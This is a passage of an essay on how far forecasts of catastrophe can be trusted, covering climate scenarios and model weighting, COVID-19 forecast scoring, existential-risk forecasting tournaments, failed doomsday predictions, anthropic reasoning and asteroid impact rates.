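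*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) recounts how the scenario came to mislead people. Although emissions had grown by 30% in the decade before 2011 and clean energy was expensive, the scenario's designers meant it as an extreme case, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios in which governments make no new effort on climate. But the energy modellers who built it communicated badly with the climate scientists who used it, and many people came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the same label that had caused trouble for Hansen. In 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. Three years later Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting it as the most likely outcome.

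In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped the old high-emissions scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such high emissions "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted some climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* adds that emissions have largely followed the middle-of-the-road scenario in recent years. The new High scenario still ends up below the old one, even though it assumes that governments roll back their current policies.

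Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that President Trump greeted the announcement with "GOOD RIDDANCE" on 17 May. He also said that the projections had been wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* says the scenario misinformed many costly regulations. King (2026), one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, credits climate action for the scenario's removal in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*. Others reply that the world was never heading for RCP8.5, so its removal is not evidence of progress.

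Hausfather, Peters and Forster think there is some truth in both of the last two views. They compare the new Medium scenario, which continues current policies and leads to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, with the average of the older scenarios without new climate policy, which is about 3.5 °C. By that reckoning, policy and technology have removed about 0.7 °C. Measured from RCP8.5 the difference would be 1.7 °C, which they reject because RCP8.5 was never the expected path. They admit that nobody can know where emissions would otherwise have gone. (These figures come from illustrative versions of the scenarios; the designers planned to publish the final ones in September 2026.)

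None of this refutes the climate models. "If emissions triple, the world will warm by about 4.5 °C" can be true even if emissions never triple. The mistake lay in treating a conditional prediction as a forecast, and its effect on belief can be large. Hausfather, Peters and Forster put the chance of 4 °C or more by 2100 at about 2% under the Medium scenario. Suppose the chance is 70% under RCP8.5 (an invented figure), and that these are the only two possible paths. Someone who gives RCP8.5 a probability of one half should then have a credence of 36% in a 4 °C world:

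0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.36

Someone who gives it a one in a hundred chance should have a credence of about 2.7%. Their credences in the catastrophe differ thirteenfold, even though they agree completely about the climate model.

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios, decline to supply the missing probabilities. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", call plausibility a subjective judgement, and say that probabilistic emissions forecasts depend on choices that researchers in the field don't widely share. They expect the High scenario to be less likely than those in the middle, because they asked for emissions "as high as plausible". They also judge all the scenarios on the assumption that climate change does no damage, which matters most for the high ones. This is honest, but readers of a projection based on the High scenario have to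 decide for themselves how likely the scenario is.

Dropping RCP8.5 also doesn't rule out severe warming. Under the new High scenario, the illustrative range for 2100 spans 2.5 to 4.4 °C because scientists remain uncertain how strongly the climate responds and how much of the emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the air. A city that planned its sea wall around an RCP8.5 projection should now consider that much flooding by that date less likely, but it has no new reason to doubt the link between warming and flooding.

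### Giving better models more weight

Climate scientists usually combine dozens of models from different institutions and give each one equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argue that this makes little sense for some questions. Several of the models they examined had almost no September sea ice in today's Arctic, while others had more in 2100 than there is now. Neither kind is much use for predicting when the ice will disappear. Modelling groups also borrow one another's code, so equal weighting can count the same code several times.

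Their scheme gives model *i* a weight of

w_i = exp(−D_i² / σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−S_ij² / σ_S²))

where the sum runs over all the other models *j*. D_i is the distance between the model's output and observations, so the top of the fraction shrinks quickly as the fit gets worse. S_ij is the distance between models *i* and *j*. If a model resembles no other, the bottom is close to 1 and has no effect. If it has an exact copy, the bottom is 2, and the two share one vote. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how severely the formula treats a poor fit and how close two models must be to count as near-duplicates. A last step rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

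In an invented example, models A and B share most of their code, fit the observations equally well (D = 0.3) and both project 2 °C of further warming. Model C is independent, fits slightly worse (D = 0.4) and projects 4 °C. The distance between A and B is 0.1, and C is 1.0 from each. With the values that Knutti and colleagues use for the Arctic, σ_D = 0.37 and σ_S = 0.5, the weights are as follows.

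| Method | A | B | C | Average projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.67 °C |
| Weight for fit only | 38% | 38% | 23% | 2.46 °C |
| Weight for fit and independence | 32% | 32% | 36% | 2.73 °C |

C loses weight for its poorer fit but gains back more than it lost because A and B are nearly the same model. The result depends heavily on σ_D. If σ_D is 0.1 instead of 0.37, the modest difference in fit reduces C's share of the total weight to less than 0.1%, even though C is the only independent model, and the average drops to 2.00 °C.

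To choose σ_D, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as the real world and used the other models, weighted, to predict it. The 5–95% range of those predictions should contain the "truth" about 90% of the time. When σ_D was below 0.37, the range contained it too rarely, a sign of overconfidence. When they kept only one model per institution, the minimum rose to 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. They concede that there is no objective way to settle the matter. The test also can't detect an error that all the models share.

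For the Arctic, Knutti and colleagues scored the models on the extent of September sea ice from 1980 to 2013, its trend, surface temperature and year-to-year temperature variation. The unweighted models were inconclusive about 2100. The weighted ones pointed to a nearly ice-free September by then under moderate emissions, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The researchers warn against scoring on the ice trend alone, because natural variation may have caused part of the recent decline, in which case the best-scoring models would be those that matched it by chance.

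### The hot models

This kind of weighting became a practical question with CMIP6, the sixth round of the project in which modelling centres run the same experiments and pool the results. Some of its models were "hot", meaning their climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) was higher than other evidence supports. RealClimate called the spread of sensitivities excessive and argued that official projections should weight the models to screen out those outside the supported range.

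Screening is the crudest form of weighting, since each model gets either full weight or none. If seven of ten models project 3 °C of warming by 2100 and three "hot" models project 5 °C, equal weights give an average of 3.6 °C, with 30% of the weight above 4 °C. Removing the hot models lowers the average to 3.0 °C and leaves nothing above 4 °C. Giving each hot model a tenth of the weight of each other model produces an average of about 3.1 °C, with 4% of the weight above 4 °C. The choice of weights therefore changes the average moderately but changes the chance of an extreme outcome much more, and people who worry about catastrophe care mainly about that chance.

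Knutti and colleagues set out the general objections to weighting, which apply here too. Anyone can measure how well a model reproduces past rainfall, but scientists don't agree on how to turn that into a measure of how well it will predict the future. Betting on a few models can produce a result that is biased or too confident. Some people also think it inappropriate for an international assessment to throw out a country's model. (This last point may explain what committees do, but it has no bearing on what anyone should believe.)

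A more serious difficulty is that modellers have often already used the past data to develop the model. Knutti and colleagues say that the best test would weight models on data up to 1990 and then check their projections for 2020, but modellers already know the data since 1990 and have used them in development. Weighting by fit may therefore favour carefully tuned models, and Mitchell's 1970 projection shows that a model can match temperatures for partly wrong reasons.

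I would still expect a sensible weighting to beat equal votes when a model is plainly wrong about something that drives the projection.

Weighting all models equally is also a choice, and it is hard to defend when one of them is known to be too sensitive. Knutti and colleagues ask anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted results as well, explain the physical reasons for each criterion, and check whether other reasonable criteria give the same answer. Even a model that warms too fast can be adequate for some purposes, since it may reach 3 °C of warming decades too early but still simulate a world at 3 °C quite well.

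### COVID-19 forecasts, scored every week

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths could be checked every week, whereas a climate modeller may wait thirty years to check a projection. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models from the Forecast Hub on weekly deaths in American states and territories, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub had asked for unconditional forecasts, so teams could not blame a bad result on an unexpected lockdown. Most models still relied on assumptions about policy and behaviour, and seven explicitly assumed that behaviour would change.

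The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a margin of error taken from earlier week-to-week changes. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better. Cramer and colleagues adjusted the scores for how difficult each model's forecasts were and scaled them so that the baseline scored 1. The table gives results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

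| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

One of the 28 models was the baseline, and nine of the others did no better than it. The model in the fourth row shows why one score is not enough. Its error was a quarter lower than the baseline's, but its 95% ranges missed almost half the outcomes, so a hospital that planned for the top of the range would often have run short.

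The combined forecast, a simple ensemble of the models submitted each week, scored better than every individual model, though only slightly better than the best two. Its advantage was consistency. It produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Different models did best in different phases of the pandemic, so a health official who relied on the best model from one wave could easily have chosen badly for the next. This is some evidence against relying too heavily on a short record when weighting models.

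Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead in all fifty states had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at that distance as at one week. But the baseline's average error grew even faster, almost doubling between one week and four. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week, and nineteen beat it at four. The models' four-week forecasts were therefore more useful compared with having no model, even though they were less accurate than the one-week forecasts.

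The worst errors came when the epidemic changed direction. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. At long horizons, most of the additional error came from underprediction, because the models did not allow enough for a new surge. A good average score can hide these errors, because most weeks resemble the week before.

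Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring only the turning points would create a different problem by favoring a model that predicts dramatic changes all the time. If the dam council judged its model only on the springs when the bank leaked, a model that predicted a leak every spring would get the best possible score.

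## What a track record can show about events that have never happened

Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths were scored every week because the disease kept killing people. There is no such record for a dam that has never burst, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. We could still check how well a forecaster predicted other unlikely events. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a very long record of this kind would not help, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who overstate rare risks.

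### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In their example, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he says 1%. If the true probability is one in a million, G overstates it ten thousandfold.

F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need to make around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing the better average score with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

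In their calculation, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of 0.01 with the logarithmic score and 0.01² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to around 0.01² and 0.01³. Each forecaster's score also varies by luck from one event to the next, with a variance of about 0.1. Averaging N scores reduces the error from luck to roughly √(0.1 ÷ N), which has to be much smaller than F's average advantage. That takes about 100 million forecasts (1 ÷ 0.01⁴) with the logarithmic score and 1 trillion (1 ÷ 0.01⁶) with the Brier score.

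These are orders of magnitude that leave out the constants. With the constants included, the figures are about two billion and two trillion, so the argument holds on its own assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's habit of overstating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Suppose forecaster A puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. A may have earned that record on everyday events while overstating the probability of every rare event by orders of magnitude.

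### Asking both forecasters the same questions

The huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different sets of events. Most of the luck in their scores then comes from ordinary questions. For example, F may have been unlucky on events with a true probability of one half, where G would have given the same forecast and taken the same penalty. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 events in 100, and the luck on those events cancels out.

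The arithmetic that follows is not from Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not work out this case. It concerns a forecast, scored with the logarithmic rule, of a single event with a true probability of one in a thousand.

| Outcome | Penalty for F, who says 0.001 | Penalty for G, who says 0.01 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | 0.001 | 0.010 | F, by 0.009 |
| It happens | 6.91 | 4.61 | G, by 2.30 |

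One occurrence of the event cancels F's gains from about 250 cases in which it doesn't happen. But the event happens only once in a thousand cases, so F still gains 0.0067 per question on average.

For events spread evenly between 0 and 1%, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 per question, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about 0.0025. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average advantage is 1.645 times its standard error, which gives

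N ≈ 1.645² × variance ÷ (average advantage)² = 2.71 × 0.0025 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

If only one question in a hundred concerns such a rare event, the number of questions needed rises a hundredfold. This comparison takes slightly fewer questions with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, although the original comparison took ten thousand times as many with the Brier score.

| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
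|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

(The last two rows treat the average difference as normally distributed, which is only roughly right when so few of the events happen.)

A thousand questions about rare events is a lot for one person, but a forecasting platform could ask that many over several years. So someone who set out to detect G's habit could do it.

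When the true probability is far below 1%, an even simpler test is to count the cases. If the probability were 1% in each of 300 comparable and independent cases, the chance that the event occurred in none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So around 300 cases without the event are enough to reject a rate of 1% at the usual 95% level. To reject the one in five hundred that the council took as its base rate for dams, an engineer would need about 1,500 dams of the same type that had each stood for ten years.

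Such a count can show that A's 1% is too high, but not that B's one in a million is right, because ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million cases without a catastrophe.

A forecaster of an unprecedented disaster, then, lacks comparable cases. G's answers to three hundred questions about coups and bank failures could show that he overstates the chance of those events. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Cosmos Institute, think such a record can't show whether he also overstates the chance of extinction. They argue that an excellent record on elections would give nobody a reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

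Bad forecasting habits probably carry over to unprecedented events more easily than skill does. If a forecaster has given a probability of 1% for every unlikely event he was asked about, from coups to meteor strikes, his 1% for extinction is almost no evidence of the actual risk. A track record can therefore discredit a forecast of an unprecedented event more easily than it can support one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards. Because its penalty for a mistaken zero is infinite, they think a person with a range of estimates in mind will rationally report the higher end. Suppose someone thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. Her best report under a proper rule is the mean, about 0.5%, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. Reporting the mean is not a bias, because it is her credence.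 If she faced many such cases and her doubts were well founded, about one in 200 would end in disaster. The mean looks inflated beside one in 1,000, which many people would pick as the middle of her range.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 in an attempt to connect short-range records with long-range warnings. The participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and superforecasters, who have a strong record on questions that resolve within about two years. They forecast both short-range events and long-range risks, explained their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others. The two groups' typical answers were far apart.

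| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report these figures, regard them all as guesses without a basis in data or theory.

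Four months of discussion barely changed the participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been updating on evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, the participants who worried most about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

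The format may also be part of the explanation. Several participants said in reply to the institute's announcement that it had made discussion hard. One had to wait over a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. He knew his teammates mostly as anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how 169 participants scored on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, with 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate of these groups. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

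Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule of "no change" does very well on unlikely events until one of them happens. Suppose each of many disasters has a true chance of one in 200. A forecaster who says zero every time gets an average Brier score of 0.005000, while one who knows the true probability does only slightly better, at 0.004975. The simple rules' success is therefore a fair reason to criticize the participants' forecasts of hydrogen prices, but it provides very little evidence about their forecasts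 of disasters.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). A fourth was about the year an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

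The superforecasters were less worried about AI than the experts, and its progress surprised them more. They may also underestimate the danger, but these four questions are limited evidence of that. The questions all follow the same trend, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and rapid progress is only one of the steps on the way to extinction. Neither group underestimated technology in general. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

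### What a missing correlation means

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result compares accuracy with opinion, because nobody yet knows the outcomes for 2100. Suppose the council scores twenty engineers on their forecasts of leaks and then asks each for the probability of a burst. If the ten best and the ten worst give the same median probability, the council can't settle the argument by siding with the best. But the agreement doesn't show that skill with leaks is useless for predicting a burst, much less that the median is wrong.

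The tournament could also easily have missed a modest correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Thirty-eight questions, several of them closely related, measure a person's skill only roughly, which weakens any observed correlation with skill. If, for illustration, a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

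So the result undermines the argument that the council should be calm about extinction because good forecasters are, as well as the opposite argument that it should be alarmed because they are. It does not justify ignoring both groups. Better evidence is scarce elsewhere. *Is it so much to ask*, an essay on forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short ranges can also do so over long ones. The outcomes for the tournament's next batch of questions will be known in 2030 and should provide evidence about forecasting over ranges of about eight years.

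The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. These scores can be calculated without waiting until 2100, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they have worked in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. But they object that this kind of scoring overcomes neither the lack of a reference class nor the difficulty of scoring rare events. The medians the institute has now published could also become the obvious figures for everyone to guess in future tournaments.

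Very small probabilities are hard even to elicit. Members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction that were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("one in how many?") than when it asked for a percentage. One of its employees said the size of the effect surprised the team, but he expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the risks before or were used to working with probabilities. He may well be right, but a much weaker effect could still change a median from 1% to 0.1%.

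### The record of failed doomsday predictions

In a post for Econlib (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan assessed predictions of disaster as a class rather than scoring individual forecasters. A colleague had argued that doubts about climate models should increase concern about both extremes, since a faulty model may predict too little warming as easily as too much. Caplan replied that people should treat every prediction of severe disaster with the utmost scepticism, because such predictions "are almost always wrong". He called this a defeasible presumption, but thought only overwhelming evidence should overturn it.

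If 100 predictions that civilisation would collapse had all been wrong, and they were independent and comparable to the next one, they would rule out, at the 95% level, a success rate above about 3%. That record would justify considerable scepticism about anyone who says collapse is coming, but much less about a scientist who gives it a 2% chance. If twenty independent warnings each correctly gave disaster a 5% chance, there would still be a 36% chance that no disaster occurred. One of Caplan's readers similarly argued that few serious climate scientists predict disaster and most warn of a small chance of it.

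A long list of false alarms can also show that an alarm is poor evidence. If prophets predict collapse just as often when it is coming as when it isn't, a new prophecy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower the odds of collapse. If the latest prophet brings measurements that earlier ones lacked, those measurements have their own likelihood ratio, which the list doesn't measure.

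### Which predictions belong on the list

Caplan's argument depends on a reference class, and *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, by a blogger called taw, shows how much the choice of class matters. A forecast of dangerous climate change belongs to mainstream science, which is usually right. It also belongs to highly politicised science, which taw considers much less reliable, and to scientific predictions of doom, which he says have all failed. He cites Paul Ehrlich's predictions about overpopulation and Matt Simmons's about the decline of oil production as examples of these failures. He sees no clear rule for choosing among the three classes.

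One of his readers calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis" and advises people to examine the causes instead. taw replies that people are so bad at reasoning about causes that even a poor reference class does better. Neither offers data, and another reader sensibly suggests collecting a list of past disputes to see which approach would have done better.

One commenter makes a more useful distinction, arguing that scientists were right about the trends in overpopulation, oil and overfishing but wrong about people's ability to adapt. taw disputes that they were right about the trends, since population growth has slowed and farming has raised total fish production. But he divides climate forecasts in much the same way, classing forecasts of the effect on the climate as politicised science and forecasts of the effect on human welfare as doomsday predictions.

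This fits the earlier evidence fairly well. Climate models predicted temperature well for a given forcing, but the people who projected the emissions did worse. A council that hears "the reservoir will fill, the dam will burst, and the city will never recover" could likewise accept the first claim based on the rainfall records and still be sceptical of the last.

The track record of a class of predictions also depends on the size of the disasters it includes. A list of warnings about floods, epidemics and bank failures would include many that came true, such as the one about New York's subway. Only predictions of global collapse have all failed, partly because nobody would be compiling the list if one had come true.

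Caplan's critic objects that many predictions failed because people heeded the warnings. Suppose 20 of the 100 predictions of collapse led to serious countermeasures. One cautious approach is to drop them, since "collapse will come unless we act" is untested if people acted. The remaining 80 failures still rule out a success rate above about 3.7%, so dropping the 20 makes little difference. But if those 20 collapses would have happened without the countermeasures, the warnings were right one time in five. The scorer therefore needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise, perhaps from a place that did nothing. Without it, a forecaster can credit the warnings for every year in which no disaster occurs.

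### Whether survival proves anything

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that humanity's long survival should not reassure us, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Observers will find themselves on a planet that has survived, no matter how often planets are destroyed. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way someone comes to have evidence limits what that evidence could have been. Because of it, the nearly four billion years that life on Earth has lasted do not show that events capable of destroying it are very rare.

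Researchers have looked for evidence that would survive a disaster on Earth. Some people worried that particle accelerators might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts everything it touches. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally, yet the other planets of the solar system are all still there after 4.6 billion years.

Vacuum decay, another feared catastrophe, is a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming or study its remains, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how rare such events must be. If sterilising events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than Earth, because few late-forming planets would survive long enough to have observers.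 They multiplied the share of habitable planets that formed at time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives that long if such events come once every τ years on average. Earth's late date rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years at the 95% level and below 1.1 billion years at the 99.9% level.

An earlier physics report had suggested that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. One estimate based on this puts the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg would insist that such a small figure is only as reliable as the argument behind it. This argument assumes that natural collisions match those in accelerators.

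In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extend the worry to events that only sometimes destroy all observers, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. They claim that the historical record systematically understates how often these events happen, because it leaves out a "shadow" of past disasters that nobody could have survived to observe. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had set out the basic model and a measure of the bias, the anthropic overconfidence parameter.

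Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on about 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true rate is one in two, so the survivors seem to underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the survivors' knowledge that they survived, which is much more likely on a planet where eruptions are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel exactly, so the survivors can use the observed frequency in the ordinary way.

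A hypothetical example shows the cancellation. Suppose the probability of an eruption in each period is either 1/11 or 1/2, and the survivors initially consider the two values equally likely. Over 22 periods they count two eruptions, and life survived both.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 periods | 79,000 to 1 for the lower rate |
| The record contains two eruptions, given survival | 15 to 1 for the higher rate |
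| Both together | about 5,200 to 1 for the lower rate |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Two eruptions in a survivor's past are evidence of a dangerous planet, but the first row outweighs that evidence. The combined ratio equals the ratio for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 tosses, where no extinction is involved.

Thomas makes the same point with a Martian named Jill, whose existence doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. She sees few eruptions in Earth's history and concludes that they are rare. An Earthling named Jack sees the same history. Unlike Jill, he couldn't have found a fatal eruption in it, but Thomas argues that what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had.

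The comparison with survivorship bias is misleading for the same reason. If a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives show nothing about the diet, because he would have found such people anyway. If he picked ten young people at random and all of them reached 100, he would have good evidence. Thomas thinks humanity's position is more like the second case.

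One step in Thomas's argument is contested. Fatal eruptions change how many people ever exist, and some philosophers think this number matters when a person reasons about which of those people she is. Thomas prefers to match credences to known chances in ordinary situations and not let them depend on such puzzles, but he expects disagreement. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that also rejects the correction, describes its conclusion as extremely uncertain.

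I find Thomas's reply convincing for the eruption model, where the arithmetic leaves little room for the correction.

For vacuum decay, it makes little practical difference whether survivors can treat their own survival as direct evidence. If they can count the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, they can rule out a mean time to decay (τ) below about 4.6 billion years at the 95% level. Tegmark and Bostrom's more cautious method rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years at the same level. Even the weaker limit implies a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 2.5 billion.

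None of this helps the doomsday prophets much. As taw points out, almost all of their failed predictions concerned famine, war or economic collapse, which would have left plenty of people alive to record them. Observation selection can't explain why those disasters are missing from the record. (It also can't explain a lack of smaller disasters of the same kind, which may be better evidence.)

Long survival is reassuring only about dangers that existed throughout that time. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits do not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. For those, the track record begins when the technology is invented. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which rules out a constant yearly chance of 4% at the 95% level. With a yearly chance of 1%, there would be a 44% chance of going 81 years without nuclear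 use, and a 63% chance of at least one use in a century.

Years without a catastrophe should still change people's beliefs somewhat. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly chance of nuclear war was equally likely to be 2% or practically zero. After 81 years without one, her credence in the 2% figure should have fallen from 50% to about 16%. For a technology only a year old, the same reasoning would lower it from 50% to 49.5%.

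## Testing a catastrophe model on smaller events

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are evidence about how often such wars start, but not about how their smoke would affect the climate. Scientists need models to predict that effect, and they can test those models only on smaller events such as oil fires, forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The dam engineers are in the same position when they check their model against leaks. These tests are most useful when the smaller event and the catastrophe involve the same processes.

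### Adequate for what

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, distinguishes two kinds of adequacy for purpose. A model is adequate on one occasion if somebody uses it and achieves the purpose, perhaps by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way and in those circumstances are very likely to succeed. Her example is a model of storm surges, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. If the model is adequate for warning American coastal towns two days ahead, forecasters who use it at the National Hurricane Center will nearly always be right about whether the water will pass a dangerous level. This may not hold if they use it in a different climate or with worse data.

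The simplest test is to try the model on a sample of the cases it is meant for. Scientists can easily do this with a model of wind turbine power output, but they don't want to wait for a reactor leak to test a model of drifting radioactive material. They can instead test that model on other materials in other places. Parker says good results may give only weak support if those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills. She adds that it is often hard to tell how strongly success in one setting supports relying on the model in another.

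Weak support is still support, so the council shouldn't throw out the dam model's record on leaks. A few questions help to show how much it is worth:

- Does the catastrophe involve a process that the small events lack? In a leak, water moves through earth that stays where it is, whereas in a burst the earth moves too.
- How far outside the tested range does the prediction lie? The engineers may have tested the model only with the reservoir at ordinary levels.
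- Could the model have passed its tests even if the part that matters were wrong? The dam model could, if none of its ten scored predictions used the formula for collapsing earth.
- Will people act differently in a catastrophe? They might drain the reservoir early, or they might panic and jam the gate.

The last question is especially important for epidemics. *A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling* (2019) points out that people's reactions affect the size of an epidemic but not the size of an earthquake. In late 2014, one set of forecasts for Ebola in Liberia predicted between 9,400 and 47,000 cases ten weeks later, but the actual number was below 7,000. The paper also describes a contest in which almost three-quarters of 22 influenza models beat a baseline built from past seasons. The contest covered seven flu seasons and no pandemic. A health ministry could reasonably use the best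 of those models to plan for an ordinary winter. But a new strain could meet a population without immunity and lead governments to close schools, and neither happened in the seasons used for the tests.

### Asteroids, where extrapolation works fairly well

Small asteroids hit the atmosphere all the time and explode high up, where satellites record the flashes. In 2002 the astronomer Peter Brown and colleagues used about 300 flashes, collected over eight and a half years, to estimate how often impacts of each size occur. They arrived at

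N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

where N is the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT. Each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer.

| Impact | Energy (kilotons) | Average interval, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| About the largest in a typical year | 5 | 1.2 years |
| Like the one over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 | 500 | 73 years |
| Like the one over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 | 10,000 | 1,100 years |
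| Stony asteroid 1 km across, at 20 km per second | 75,000,000 | 3.3 million years |

The flashes came from objects between one and ten metres across. The last row therefore extends the formula to an object at least a hundred times as wide and a million times as heavy.

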